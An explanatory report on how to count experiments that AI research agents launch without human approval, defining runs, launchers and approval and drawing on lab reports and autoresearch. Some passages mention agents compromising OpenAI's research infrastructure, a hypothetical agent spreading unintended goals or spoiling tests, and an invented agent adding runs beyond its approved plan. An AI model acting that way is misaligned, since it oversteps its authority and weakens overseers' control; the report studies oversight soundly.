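# Counting experiments that AI research agents launch without human approval

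## How AI agents launch experiments, and why people want to count the unapproved ones

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster (a large group of machines that share work). Companies that develop AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use these agents to improve their own models. The agents write code and run experiments in which they train small models, test them, read the results and start more experiments. Sometimes a person approves an experiment before it begins, but a single approval may cover hundreds of experiments, and sometimes the agent starts one without requesting approval.

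Outside researchers have proposed that developers report how much experimenting AI agents do without a person's approval. An obvious way to do this is to give the unapproved share as a percentage. Knowing what agents launch, and how, helps clarify what that percentage includes.

### Runs, sweeps and evaluations

A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with one fixed configuration. In a training run, the program feeds a model a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, so that its predictions improve. The configuration is what the researcher chooses in advance, such as the data, the size of the model and the learning rate (how much each step changes the numbers). An evaluation is a run that tests a model without training it, for example by giving it a thousand mathematics problems and marking the answers.

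A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings. For example, a researcher who doesn't know the best learning rate for a new model might try six and keep the one that works best. A study is all the runs that serve one research question, and a sweep is one kind of study.

Researchers measure computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. A small training run on eight chips for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours, and a sweep of twelve such runs uses 288. Evaluating one of the small models on two chips for an hour uses 2. These are round numbers for small experiments, and actual usage varies by several orders of magnitude. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the full training of its V3 model in 2024 used about 2.8 million GPU-hours. That is more than 100,000 times as much as the small training run above, but a plain count of runs would count each as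 one.

### One experiment from request to result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. An invented but ordinary example shows where in that sequence an agent could stop and ask a human.

A researcher asks an AI agent to find out whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small model better at school mathematics. This request is the first opportunity for a human decision. The researcher could use it to set the number of runs or cap the GPU-hours, but asks only to see a plan.

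The agent reads the existing code and some earlier results, then drafts the plan. It will train the model on both versions of the data, at six learning rates each, and evaluate every resulting model. That makes twelve training runs and twelve evaluations, which will take 312 GPU-hours in all. The agent then asks whether to go ahead, and the researcher agrees. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called Plan Mode. The user reads the whole plan, can edit it, and approves it once instead of approving each action. Anthropic built it this way because, it says, users who face dozens of prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them.

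Next the agent writes the training script and configuration files. It could ask before changing any file, and a colleague could review the code before anything runs. By default, Claude Code must ask before it modifies code or systems, but users can grant it lasting permission for routine tasks so that it no longer asks about them.

Then the agent sends each run as a job to the cluster scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them chips as chips become free. A job typically names the program, its configuration, the number of chips and a time limit. The scheduler can automatically check whether the agent's account has permission and enough quota left. A company could also have the scheduler hold every job until a named person releases it, which would be the last chance to refuse a run before it uses any computing time.

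While the jobs run, the agent watches for failures. One run crashes in its first minute because of a wrong file path, and the agent corrects the path and resubmits the job. It could have asked first, but few researchers would want it to. A person can also stop any job midway. That is a form of control, but it isn't approval, which by definition comes before the launch.

By midnight the 24 runs have finished. The agent compares the scores and finds that the best one came from the highest learning rate it tried, so a still higher rate might do better. It could report this and wait until morning, but it picks three higher rates and submits six more training runs and six more evaluations, which use another 156 GPU-hours. Human approval is easiest to skip at this point, because no new request prompts the runs and the agent already has the code, the permissions and a sensible reason. The next day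 the researcher receives an answer based on 36 completed runs but had agreed to only 24 of them.

In real projects, a single human decision can lead to much more work by agents. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again, for 800 cumulative hours. Their results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week; the agents closed 97%, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project used about $18,000 of compute, which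 would buy 6,000 GPU-hours at an assumed price of $3 each. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Anyone counting unapproved experiments has to decide whether choosing a problem amounts to approving the experiments that follow from it.

### How many agents are at work

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organization Apollo Research, quotes the figure.

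OpenAI instead reports a ratio of agent work to human work. It divides the total hours its agents run by eight to get "agent-workdays", then compares these with the workdays of the people in its research organization. Until June 2026 the agents' total was below the humans'. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues take a ratio of 5.7 from OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. Between the two reports, agent work rose from about 25 hours per human workday to about 46, or from roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work to nearly two.

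Neither figure measures the number of experiments, because an agent may spend a whole day on one bug or submit a hundred jobs in a minute, and many of the 30,000 may never use the cluster. But the figures do show that asking a person about each step now causes substantial delays. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, and each question that a company removes shortens that wait.

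The number of jobs can be large as well. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anyone counting experiments that day would have had to decide whether to include those tests.

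### Why count

One reason to count is to track how far AI research has become automated. Public benchmark scores are a poor guide because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they may not reflect what happens in real research, and most of them concentrate on software engineering. The share of code that AI writes is no longer much help either, because at Anthropic it has passed 90% and can't rise much further. Starting an experiment is closer to a research decision than writing a line of code is. Anthropic expects the question for people to become which experiments are worth running, now that carrying them out takes almost no human time. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a worry behind the company's own measurements, that agents will move from collaborating with people to making the consequential choices, such as which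 direction research should take.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that any proportion between human and AI activity is likely to be inflated, because agents are so fast and companies use them so freely. This objection also applies to the share of experiments that are unapproved. That share could rise from 50% to 95% because agents had taken over real decisions, or because they had started running thousands of trivial tests that no human would have bothered with, and the percentage alone would not show which. Pistillo and colleagues suggest looking at the computing power that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion.

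People also want to know whether human control is keeping up. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". Faster agents produce more experiments to review per hour, while reviewers' hours stay the same. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

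Pistillo and colleagues are concerned about agents with goals their developers did not intend. If such an agent can launch training runs and evaluations freely, it could pass its goals on to the next model or spoil the tests meant to detect them. That scenario is still hypothetical, but agents have already compromised research infrastructure at OpenAI. After discovering this, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July 2026, then restored it with heavy restrictions. After a discovery like that, a company would want to know which of its recent runs a person had chosen. A record of approvals would provide that information, and counting the unapproved runs requires such a record.

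Approval is only part of control, though. The definition of oversight that Chan and colleagues use requires someone to understand the process as well as steer it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. If they are right, a company could reduce its unapproved share to zero by having tired people click "yes" without understanding the experiments, and be no safer. A high unapproved share is therefore better evidence of weak control than a low share is of strong control.

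The last reason to count unapproved experiments is to check whether promises of human oversight are being kept. A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Company leaders have since made similar commitments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) without human oversight. OpenAI says that people currently set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up. An outsider could in principle test this description.

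If the records showed that agents had launched the training of a successor model without human approval, the developer would have broken the 2024 rule on any reading. It is harder to say whether small unapproved experiments break it. If the result of a 24-GPU-hour test of duplicate removal goes into the recipe for the next model, the test was one step of the improvement, even though it does not look like a system improving itself, and a few thousand such steps may be most of the improvement. The rule also requires human "assistance" as well as approval, and a count of approvals does not measure assistance.

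### The share as a fraction

Written out, the measure is simple:

$$\text{unapproved share} = \frac{\text{experiments that agents launched without approval}}{\text{all experiments counted}}$$

Every term in the count is open to dispute. An "experiment" may be a run, a sweep or a whole study. "Launched" may mean that the agent submitted the job, or that it also chose what to run. "Approval" may mean a decision about one named run, consent to a plan, or a budget someone granted earlier. "All experiments counted" may or may not include evaluations, crashed jobs and runs people started by hand.

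In the duplicate-removal example, the unapproved share is 0% if the study is the unit, because there was one experiment and the researcher approved its plan. The share is 33% if the run is the unit, because 12 of the 36 completed runs had no approval. If agreeing to a plan does not count as approving the runs in it, the share is 100%.

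## What counts as one experiment, and when an agent has launched it

An "experiment" can range from a five-minute test to a project lasting months. The software that researchers use doesn't provide a standard definition, because each program has its own terms.

### What the tools call an experiment

MLflow and Weights & Biases (W&B) keep records of training runs so that researchers can compare them later. Optuna searches for good settings, such as the best learning rate, by trying many in turn. Slurm is a cluster scheduler. Their documentation, including W&B's *Overview* and Slurm's *Job Array Support*, gives the main terms these meanings:

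| Tool | Term | Meaning | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | experiment | a named group of runs for one task | study |
| MLflow | run | one execution of a piece of code | run |
| W&B | run | one unit of computation that W&B logs | run, sweep or neither |
| Optuna | study | one optimization of one objective | sweep |
| Optuna | trial | one execution of the function that returns a score | usually a run |
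| Slurm | job | one request for computing, alone or in an array | scheduler job |

An MLflow experiment is more like a folder than a test. A W&B run can be a training run, a whole sweep or just a dataset download. When several processes share the work of training one model, W&B's *class wandb.Run* allows either one run for all of them or one run per process, so a training run on eight chips, with one process per chip, may appear as one record or eight.

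Grouping runs also adds records. An MLflow tutorial creates 25 runs in five rounds of five, then recommends placing each round under a "parent run". This raises the total to 30 records, although the five parent runs only group the others.

In Slurm, the number of records can be far too low. A single command can submit a job array, a set of similar jobs that differ by an index number. Slurm creates one record for the whole array and adds others only as individual jobs start or change. A sample listing in the documentation has four lines for running jobs and one for the 1,020 jobs still waiting. By default, an array can hold about a thousand jobs, and administrators can raise the limit to about four million.

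Research papers also differ on what counts as one experiment. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents improve models, a "run" is an agent's entire session on one task. The agent has eight chips and a time limit, and decides for itself how often to train and test during the run.

### Five possible units

A project at Meta shows how much the count can vary with the definition of an experiment. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe AI agents that spent 31 days improving a model that ranks suggested searches on a large platform. In each round, the agents usually proposed seven changes, wrote the code for each and trained the seven altered models in parallel. An eighth run, called a variance probe, helped the agents tell real improvements from chance. The project had 131 rounds and 1,252 completed runs, of which 1,097 tested a change and 155 were probes.

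The scheduler job is the easiest unit to count, because the cluster already keeps the records and every job that starts uses chips. But the number of jobs depends on how someone divides the work. An agent can reserve eight chips for a day as one job and train a hundred small models inside it, or it can split one long training run into ten jobs to stay under a time limit. Some jobs only prepare data. At Meta, 2,798 of 4,050 attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of temporary infrastructure faults, so counting attempts would give more than three times the number of completed runs. Those failures used only about 600 of the project's roughly 5,600 job-hours.

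A run has one configuration and normally one result, which makes it the most natural thing to log. But a count of runs doesn't reflect their size, as the comparison with DeepSeek's V3 showed. At Meta, an average completed run took about four hours on 64 chips, or about 257 GPU-hours. A count of runs also doesn't show how many repeat the same configuration. In one project in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, an agent trained 12 configurations with five random seeds each (a seed fixes the program's random choices). A researcher could fairly count these 60 runs as 12 experiments or as one.

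Counting sweeps captures each decision to explore a range of settings, but a search over two settings counts the same as a search over a thousand. This method also misses the many runs that aren't part of a sweep. Meta's rounds aren't sweeps, though they look similar, because each of the seven candidates could alter a different part of the model.

A study is probably closest to what researchers mean when they say they ran an experiment. Each study follows a research question, so readers can see what the computing was for. But a count of studies doesn't show follow-up work, such as the twelve runs that the agent added at midnight in the duplicate-removal study. Someone also has to judge where one study ends and the next begins, and an agent that labels its own work could keep a single study open for months.

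A whole line of research is a still larger unit. Bodkin and colleagues use a unit of about this size, the "contribution", which is a piece of work for which some person or team is accountable. It may include hundreds of agents running at once. This unit suits their purpose of choosing work that people must then explain to an auditor, but it is close to useless for counting unapproved experiments. A person nearly always chose the line of research, so the unapproved share would stay near zero whatever the agents did.

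The run is the best unit to record because readers can group a full list of runs, each labeled with its sweep and study, to count the larger units. They can't recover the runs from a list of studies. Anyone publishing the share of experiments launched without human approval still has to state the unit, because the choice of unit alone can change that share from near zero to nearly 100%. Reporting total GPU-hours alongside the count would show how large the runs were.

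Some experiments fall outside all five units. *Prime Agent* (2026) includes a test in which AI agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents sometimes tested an idea without using the training program, for example by simulating a new training method on synthetic data. The researchers found these experiments by classifying the complete traces of 18 agent sessions by hand. One group of sessions contained three such experiments and 331 training runs. It seems reasonable to leave these experiments out of the count while they are this rare and use so little computing, but a developer should say that it has left them out.

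### Hard cases

Choosing the run as the unit still leaves cases in which two careful people would get different totals.

If a run crashes and restarts with the same configuration, the restart is a second attempt at the same run and doesn't add to the count. Small repairs don't add to it either. According to AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, a guide for engineers, fixing a typo may restore the experiment that the researcher intended, whereas changing the dataset or the resource allowance normally creates a different one. So an agent that corrects a file path is continuing the same run, but it has begun a new one if it shrinks the model to fit into memory.

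A run that never finishes should count once, because it used chips. The figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many such runs Meta had. The system automatically resubmits a job up to two times after a temporary fault, so the 1,252 completed runs can account for at most 2,504 failures. The remaining 294 failures would come from runs that never finished, each of which could fail up to three times. At least 98 runs therefore started and never finished, unless something else also resubmitted jobs.

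A smoke test is a very short run, perhaps two minutes long, that checks whether the code works. It meets the definition of a run but provides no evidence about the research question. A minimum duration is a poor way to exclude smoke tests, because two minutes on 64 chips use about 2.1 GPU-hours, roughly 25 times as much as a real five-minute experiment on one chip. A "smoke test" label isn't reliable if the agent applies it to its own work. It is easier to check the run's output and leave the run out of the count if it produced no score and no saved model. That rule would also exclude the tests Claude used to track down the faulty debugging flag at Anthropic, as long as they showed only whether a job crashed.

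Many training programs automatically evaluate the model at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. For example, the Mintlify guide to nanochat, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training small language models, describes a three-hour training run of 16,704 steps with an evaluation every 3,000 steps, which makes five evaluations during the run and one at the end. Each covers 22 benchmarks, which makes 132 benchmark evaluations in total. They all belong to one training run, because the person or agent that launched it had already fixed the schedule and nobody made a further decision.

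If an agent later submits the same evaluation as its own job, it counts as a separate run, so the total again depends on how the work is divided into jobs. The 36 runs in the duplicate-removal study would have been 18 if the training script had tested each model itself. Reporting training runs and evaluations on separate lines makes this problem visible but doesn't remove it.

Forking a run means branching off from some point in it and continuing with something changed. The branch has a new configuration, so it is a new run, and its GPU-hours start at the fork. *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, explains how to fork a run in W&B, which leaves the original run unchanged. The page also describes rewinding, which returns to a chosen step and corrects or extends the run's history from there. A count of run records could miss an experiment that an agent starts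 by rewinding. The fork rule matters most when a person launches a very large training run and an agent forks it near the end with different data. The agent has then launched its own run, even though most of the computing behind the result came from the person's run.

Runs that stop early count in full because the agent has already launched them. The agent in *Into the Unknown* mentions 51 runs that it stopped at epoch 350 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If all 51 belonged to its set of 60, counting only full-length runs would give nine. Excluding stopped runs would also let a developer lower its count by having its agents stop every run just before the end.

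Adaptive searches, in which each result determines the next setting, are the hardest of these cases. In a typical Optuna study, a fixed algorithm uses the scores so far to pick the next setting, and repeats this 100 times. If each trial trains one model, that makes 100 runs. They form a single sweep, provided that someone set the range of settings and the number of trials before the first run. An AI agent can also use the scores to pick the next setting, but it can widen the range or rewrite the model too. Once it goes outside the original range, it has started a new sweep. In the duplicate-removal study, the three higher learning rates that the agent tried at midnight are a second sweep.

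### Counting a night of autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an AI agent experiments for hours after a person starts it once. The agent may edit only one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it (Karpathy, 2026). The agent changes something, trains the model for five minutes on one chip and checks how well it predicts text. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and tries again. The person writes the agent's instructions in a separate file, program.md. Verdent quotes an instruction from that file not to pause and ask whether to continue, because the human might be asleep.

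Karpathy uses "experiment" in three senses on one page. The word first means the five-minute run that a user starts by hand to check the installation, and then means each of the agent's runs, which number about 12 an hour. In the suggested opening message, which proposes to "kick off a new experiment", it means the whole session.

Karpathy expects about 100 experiments in a night, which at five minutes each takes eight hours and 20 minutes of training. The real rate must be a little lower than 12 an hour, because the five minutes exclude start-up time. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces Karpathy's announcement and a chart of one session with 83 experiments, 15 of which the agent kept. Each was a complete five-minute run, so the training took just under seven hours, which fits in a single night. The list of kept changes begins with "baseline", so one of the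 83 was apparently the unchanged original program.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports the best-known figure, which is that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take more than 58 hours on one chip, but two days is only 48 hours. Some runs may have crashed early or run in parallel, or "two days" may be approximate. The figure may also come from a different set-up, since Tan mentions a larger version on eight chips that had reached 276 experiments and kept 29. The 276 and the 700 may overlap, so adding them could count some experiments twice.

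Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on his company's data. According to Kahn, he reported 37 experiments overnight. At five minutes each, they would have taken only about three hours, so his runs were probably longer. Lütke also used a variant to make ordinary software faster. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this project produced 93 commits (saved changes to the code) from around 120 experiments, so counting commits would have given a total about a fifth too low. Counting only runs that train or evaluate a model would have given zero, because the agent was timing software.

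The next table counts Karpathy's 83-run session and Meta's 31-day project in each unit.

| Unit | Autoresearch session | Meta project |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler jobs | 0 | 4,050 attempts |
| Runs | 83 | 1,252 completed |
| Sweeps | 0 | 0, but 131 rounds |
| Studies | 1 | 1 |
| Lines of research | 1, shared with later sessions | 1, shared with an earlier version |
| GPU-hours | about 7 | about 360,000 |

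The autoresearch session has no scheduler jobs because the agent starts the training program directly on the machine. A developer that counted experiments from its cluster's logs would miss all of that night's experiments. The count of zero sweeps is more debatable. Many of the changes the agent kept were simple adjustments to settings, such as raising one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8, and critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered older methods for automatic tuning. According to Kahn, he replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Nobody fixed a range of settings in advance, so the session was not a sweep under the rule for adaptive searches.

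Although there were 83 runs, together they used less than a third of the computing of one 24-GPU-hour training run in the duplicate-removal study. An average run at Meta used as much computing as 37 nights of such runs.

### Who launched the run

In autoresearch, a person starts the session and the agent starts each run in it. At a company it can be harder to say who launched a run, because the idea, configuration, submission and credentials may come from four different people or programs. AI Engineer recommends a record structure, based on the web standard PROV, that separates activities from the actors responsible for them, which helps when a run has several actors with different roles.

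The source of an idea is a poor test of who launched a run. At Meta, engineers sometimes put suggestions into a file that the agents read, and the agents also took ideas from published papers. Li and colleagues say the engineers once pointed the agents toward one type of model component when progress had stalled. If the agents then built and trained ten versions of it, it would be odd to say that the engineers had launched ten runs. Logs can also record an idea's source only partly. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that records which agent role proposed each trial, but that record can't show where the agent got the idea.

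Credentials are easy to look up but often misleading about who launched a job. A standard Slurm queue listing has a column for the user's name but none that distinguishes a person from an agent, so jobs that an agent launches through a researcher's account look exactly like the researcher's own. Credentials do show whose permission the agent used, which matters for security.

That leaves the configuration and the submission, and a good definition needs both. An agent has launched a run if it submitted the run, directly or through a program it started, and if it could choose whether the run started or how it was configured. This definition does not depend on whether the run was approved. All 36 runs in the duplicate-removal study meet it, including the 24 that the researcher agreed to.

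Suppose a researcher tells an agent to run a particular script with a learning rate of 0.001 and seed 7, and the agent types the command. The agent chose nothing, so the researcher launched the run. If the researcher had said "try a lower learning rate", the agent would have picked the number and launched the run itself. Choosing only a queue or a time limit for the job doesn't make the agent the launcher. An agent may also write the entire configuration and a person may submit it after barely looking. By this definition the person launched that run, which is one reason a low count of agent launches doesn't prove that people are paying attention.

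Subagents, which work under another agent, create a risk of counting launches twice. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an agent called the Advisor works with others called Workers, and each Worker normally runs three trials per round. With four Workers, a round would contain 12 launches. The Advisor's instructions add none, because an instruction doesn't commit any computer chips. If the Advisor dictated every setting, one could argue that it launched the trials instead of the Workers, but the total would still be 12 launches by agents.

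Whoever schedules a pipeline launches every experiment it runs. If a researcher schedules a program to evaluate the newest model every night, the researcher has launched all of those evaluations, including the ones that run months later when everyone has forgotten about them. If an agent sets up the same schedule, the agent has launched the evaluations, even those that run after its session has ended.

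Sometimes the schedule starts an agent instead of a run. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes a simple script that starts a new agent for every experiment, one after another. Each agent reads the earlier results, changes the code, trains for five minutes and exits. The agent launches the run, because it decides what to train and the script controls only the timing.

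*Athanor* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent had set up a program that watched its training log and woke it when a certain event appeared. After one such alert, the agent examined the results and wrote new training code. It then stopped the current job, which had been running for two hours and 40 minutes, and started training with the new code. Although the alert prompted the agent to look, the agent chose to start the new run. Automatic resubmission, as at Meta, involves no such choice, so it is only another attempt at a run the agent had already launched.

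Agents also start other agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes a future stage of AI adoption at which "most agents are kicked off by Claude" and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. When one agent starts another, the launcher of any resulting experiment is the agent that submits the run. Starting an agent doesn't count as launching an experiment, because the new agent may never train or test a model. The log still needs to record which agent started which, back to a person, so that someone can find the human decision that might count as approval.

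### Which experiments go in the denominator

The denominator could be all experiments, including those that people launched, or agent launches alone. The two versions of the unapproved share are related in a simple way:

$$\frac{\text{unapproved}}{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{agent-launched}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{unapproved}}{\text{agent-launched}}$$

Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs in January. People launch 600 and agents launch 400, of which 200 have no approval. Unapproved runs are 20% of all runs and 50% of agent launches. In June the company again makes 1,000 runs, but people launch 100 and agents launch 900, of which 450 have no approval. Unapproved runs are now 45% of all runs but still 50% of agent launches.

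Dividing by agent launches shows how often agents go ahead without a person's approval, which hasn't changed in this example. Dividing by all experiments shows what share of the company's experiments go ahead without a person's decision, and that share has more than doubled. All experiments make the better denominator because promises of human oversight are about this second measure. The company should also publish the fraction of experiments that agents launched, so that readers can calculate both.

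Dividing by agent launches also makes the share easier to distort. Suppose researchers had dictated 300 of their own January runs to agents instead of typing the commands. If the company counted these as agent launches with approval, the unapproved share of agent launches would fall from 50% (200 of 400) to 29% (200 of 700), even though the experiments and the amount of human control were the same. The unapproved share of all runs would still be 20%.

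Using all experiments has its own weakness, because routine work can dominate the count. If the company also ran 4,000 scheduled evaluations in January and included them, the 20% would become 4%. This is another reason to report evaluations on a separate line. The company also has to find the runs that people start on their own machines, outside the cluster, or the share will be too high.

Any exclusion has to apply to both the numerator and the denominator, and readers need to know about it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* discloses its exclusions in a few sentences. It reports 1,197 trials for its three main sessions and lists another 600 from control sessions separately. It also says that it left out two older sets of 91 trials each and counted one group of 200 only once. A reader who prefers a broader count can add the control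 trials and the two older sets to get 1,979.

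## What counts as human approval

A decision counts as human approval if it meets six conditions: it is made by an identified human, before launch, about a known experiment, with enough information to judge the experiment and real power to refuse it, and it is recorded. In the duplicate-removal study, the researcher's agreement to the plan for 24 runs meets all six. Changing one detail of that example at a time shows why each condition is needed.

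### Six conditions

Suppose the researcher's team shares one login for the approval page, and someone reads the plan and clicks "approve". The log shows what was decided and when, but not who decided. Nobody can ask that person why they agreed, or rule out that the agent used the login itself. So in practice, an approval counts as coming from an identified human only if it was made with a personal login that agents can't use.

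Now suppose chips come free at 8:50 and the agent starts the jobs, but the researcher doesn't approve the plan until 9:00. The researcher may have judged the plan just as carefully, but can now only choose between continuing the runs and stopping them. A job held in the queue hasn't launched, because it doesn't commit any chips, so a person who releases it approves it before it launches.

It must also be clear which experiment the person approved. Suppose an agent fully explains two plans, one for a small model and one for a model ten times the size, and the researcher studies them and replies, "Yes, go ahead." The researcher had one plan in mind, but the reply doesn't show which. Blanket approvals are a harder case, because it is unclear whether a person can approve a whole class of experiments before anyone has specified the individual ones.

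If an approval page shows only "Job 48213", a "yes" button and a "no" button, it identifies the experiment exactly, but the researcher can't tell whether the job is a two-hour test or a month of training. For a small run, a few lines are probably enough: the research question, what will change, the data, the size of the model, the expected GPU-hours and what will happen to the result. A large training run needs far more detail. This condition concerns what the approver could see. Anyone with a saved copy of the page can check that, though it is much harder to check what the approver understood.

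A click counts as approval only if a refusal would have stopped the run. If the jobs start whichever button the researcher presses, the click isn't an approval, even if the page shows the full plan. Pressure can also take away the choice, for example when a director has promised the result by Friday and won't accept a delay from a junior approver. Past refusals that stopped runs are good evidence that a new refusal would have worked too. An unbroken series of approvals is ambiguous, because every plan may have been good.

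A researcher could agree to an agent's plan on an unrecorded voice call. That may be good enough for running the project, but nobody can count it. A note by the agent that the researcher agreed isn't a substitute, because the agent could have misunderstood or made it up. The approval system has to create the record when the researcher decides. Counting experiments without such a record as unapproved makes the unapproved share somewhat too high, but it also gives companies a reason to keep records.

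### Things that resemble approval

An instruction usually comes before there is an experiment to approve. When the researcher asked whether removing duplicates would help, nobody had yet chosen the learning rates or the number of runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how much an instruction leaves open. It used an AI classifier to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and who made each one. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. Most of this was ordinary software work, but in research, a choice that looks like a detail of "how", such as the range of learning rates, can determine the result.

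A standing permission lets an agent use a tool without asking each time. In June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a standing permission that let the agent run any command, or any program in a language such as Python, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Training scripts are usually Python programs, so a permission like that can let an agent start any number of training runs. The person who granted it may have done so months earlier to save time, without knowing about any of those experiments.

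Monitoring happens after launch. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. This was quick for human review, but an autoresearch agent could have finished three of its five-minute experiments before the first alert.

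The ability to interrupt is a better substitute for approval, but it doesn't work for counting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, but does require being in a position to intervene when it matters. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), while experienced users, who approve fewer actions one by one, interrupt in about 9%. This is a reasonable view of how to supervise an agent, but someone can stop nearly any run on a company's cluster, so the unapproved share would be close to zero whatever people did. Chan and colleagues distinguish "oversight capacity", the ability to oversee, from the oversight people actually achieve, because a company may forgo oversight to save money or through negligence. For example, the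 researcher who was asleep at midnight had the capacity to stop the extra runs but wasn't overseeing them.

Review afterwards can keep a bad result out of the next model, but it can't prevent the run. It also covers very little of what agents do. From Anthropic's published figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people there read about 50 agent transcripts a week out of 50 to 100 million, or one in every one to two million. Those reviewers are looking for misbehavior and have no reason to ask whether an experiment was worth running. A company could let agents run experiments freely but require approval before a result is used in the next model, and it would then need to count the two kinds of decision separately.

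### Hard cases

Agents often change a plan after a person has approved it. Anthropic explains that users of Claude Code's Plan Mode can still step in after approving a plan, but only if they notice the change. The fairest rule is to count a run as approved only if it was in the plan the person approved. Under that rule, the runs the agent added at midnight in the duplicate-removal study were not approved.

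The test for whether a restart is a new run also applies to small changes. The approval still covers a run after the agent corrects a file path, but not after it shrinks the model, unless the plan allowed for that. Comparing configuration files won't always reveal a change, because an agent could replace the contents of a dataset without editing the configuration that points to it. The experiment that ran would then differ from the one the person approved.

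Approving code does not by itself approve the runs that use it. Suppose a colleague reviews an agent's new training script on Monday and agrees that it can join the shared codebase, and by Friday the agent has used the script for 30 runs. None of those runs has human approval, because the colleague judged whether the code was correct and may not have known that any of the runs would happen. Accepting code does count as approving a run if the reviewed files include the run's complete configuration, accepting them starts the run automatically, and the reviewer knows this, because the reviewer is then also deciding to launch the run.

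The opposite case, in which a person approves a run without reading its code, is more common. It counts as human approval because a plan can contain enough information to judge the experiment. But the approval doesn't cover anything the code does that the plan didn't describe.

An automated reviewer is an AI system that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human. It generally compares each proposed action with a set of rules and the user's request. It allows most actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's reviewer as "a substitute for a human approver". In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for several groups of customers. It was already the default for Claude Code within Anthropic, where it once stopped an agent from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of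 chips.

The automated reviewer's "allow" isn't an approval, because no human decides. The reviewer checks whether a run is safe, while a human approver also considers whether it is worth doing. The reviewer could allow a sweep of a thousand safe but pointless runs that a person paying for the computing would refuse. Someone switched the reviewer on and may have adjusted its rules, but that only gives standing permission for the runs it allows. If the reviewer blocks a run and a person then reviews the plan and agrees to it, that person's decision counts as approval.

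Runs that only an automated reviewer allowed count as unapproved, but they aren't necessarily more dangerous. The reviewer may stop more harmful actions than a person would, and a company could reasonably prefer it. The count needs to list these runs separately, partly because a change in software can change the unapproved share. If a company counts every click on a launch prompt as an approval and then replaces the prompts with an automated reviewer, its unapproved share could jump even though the agents run the same experiments.

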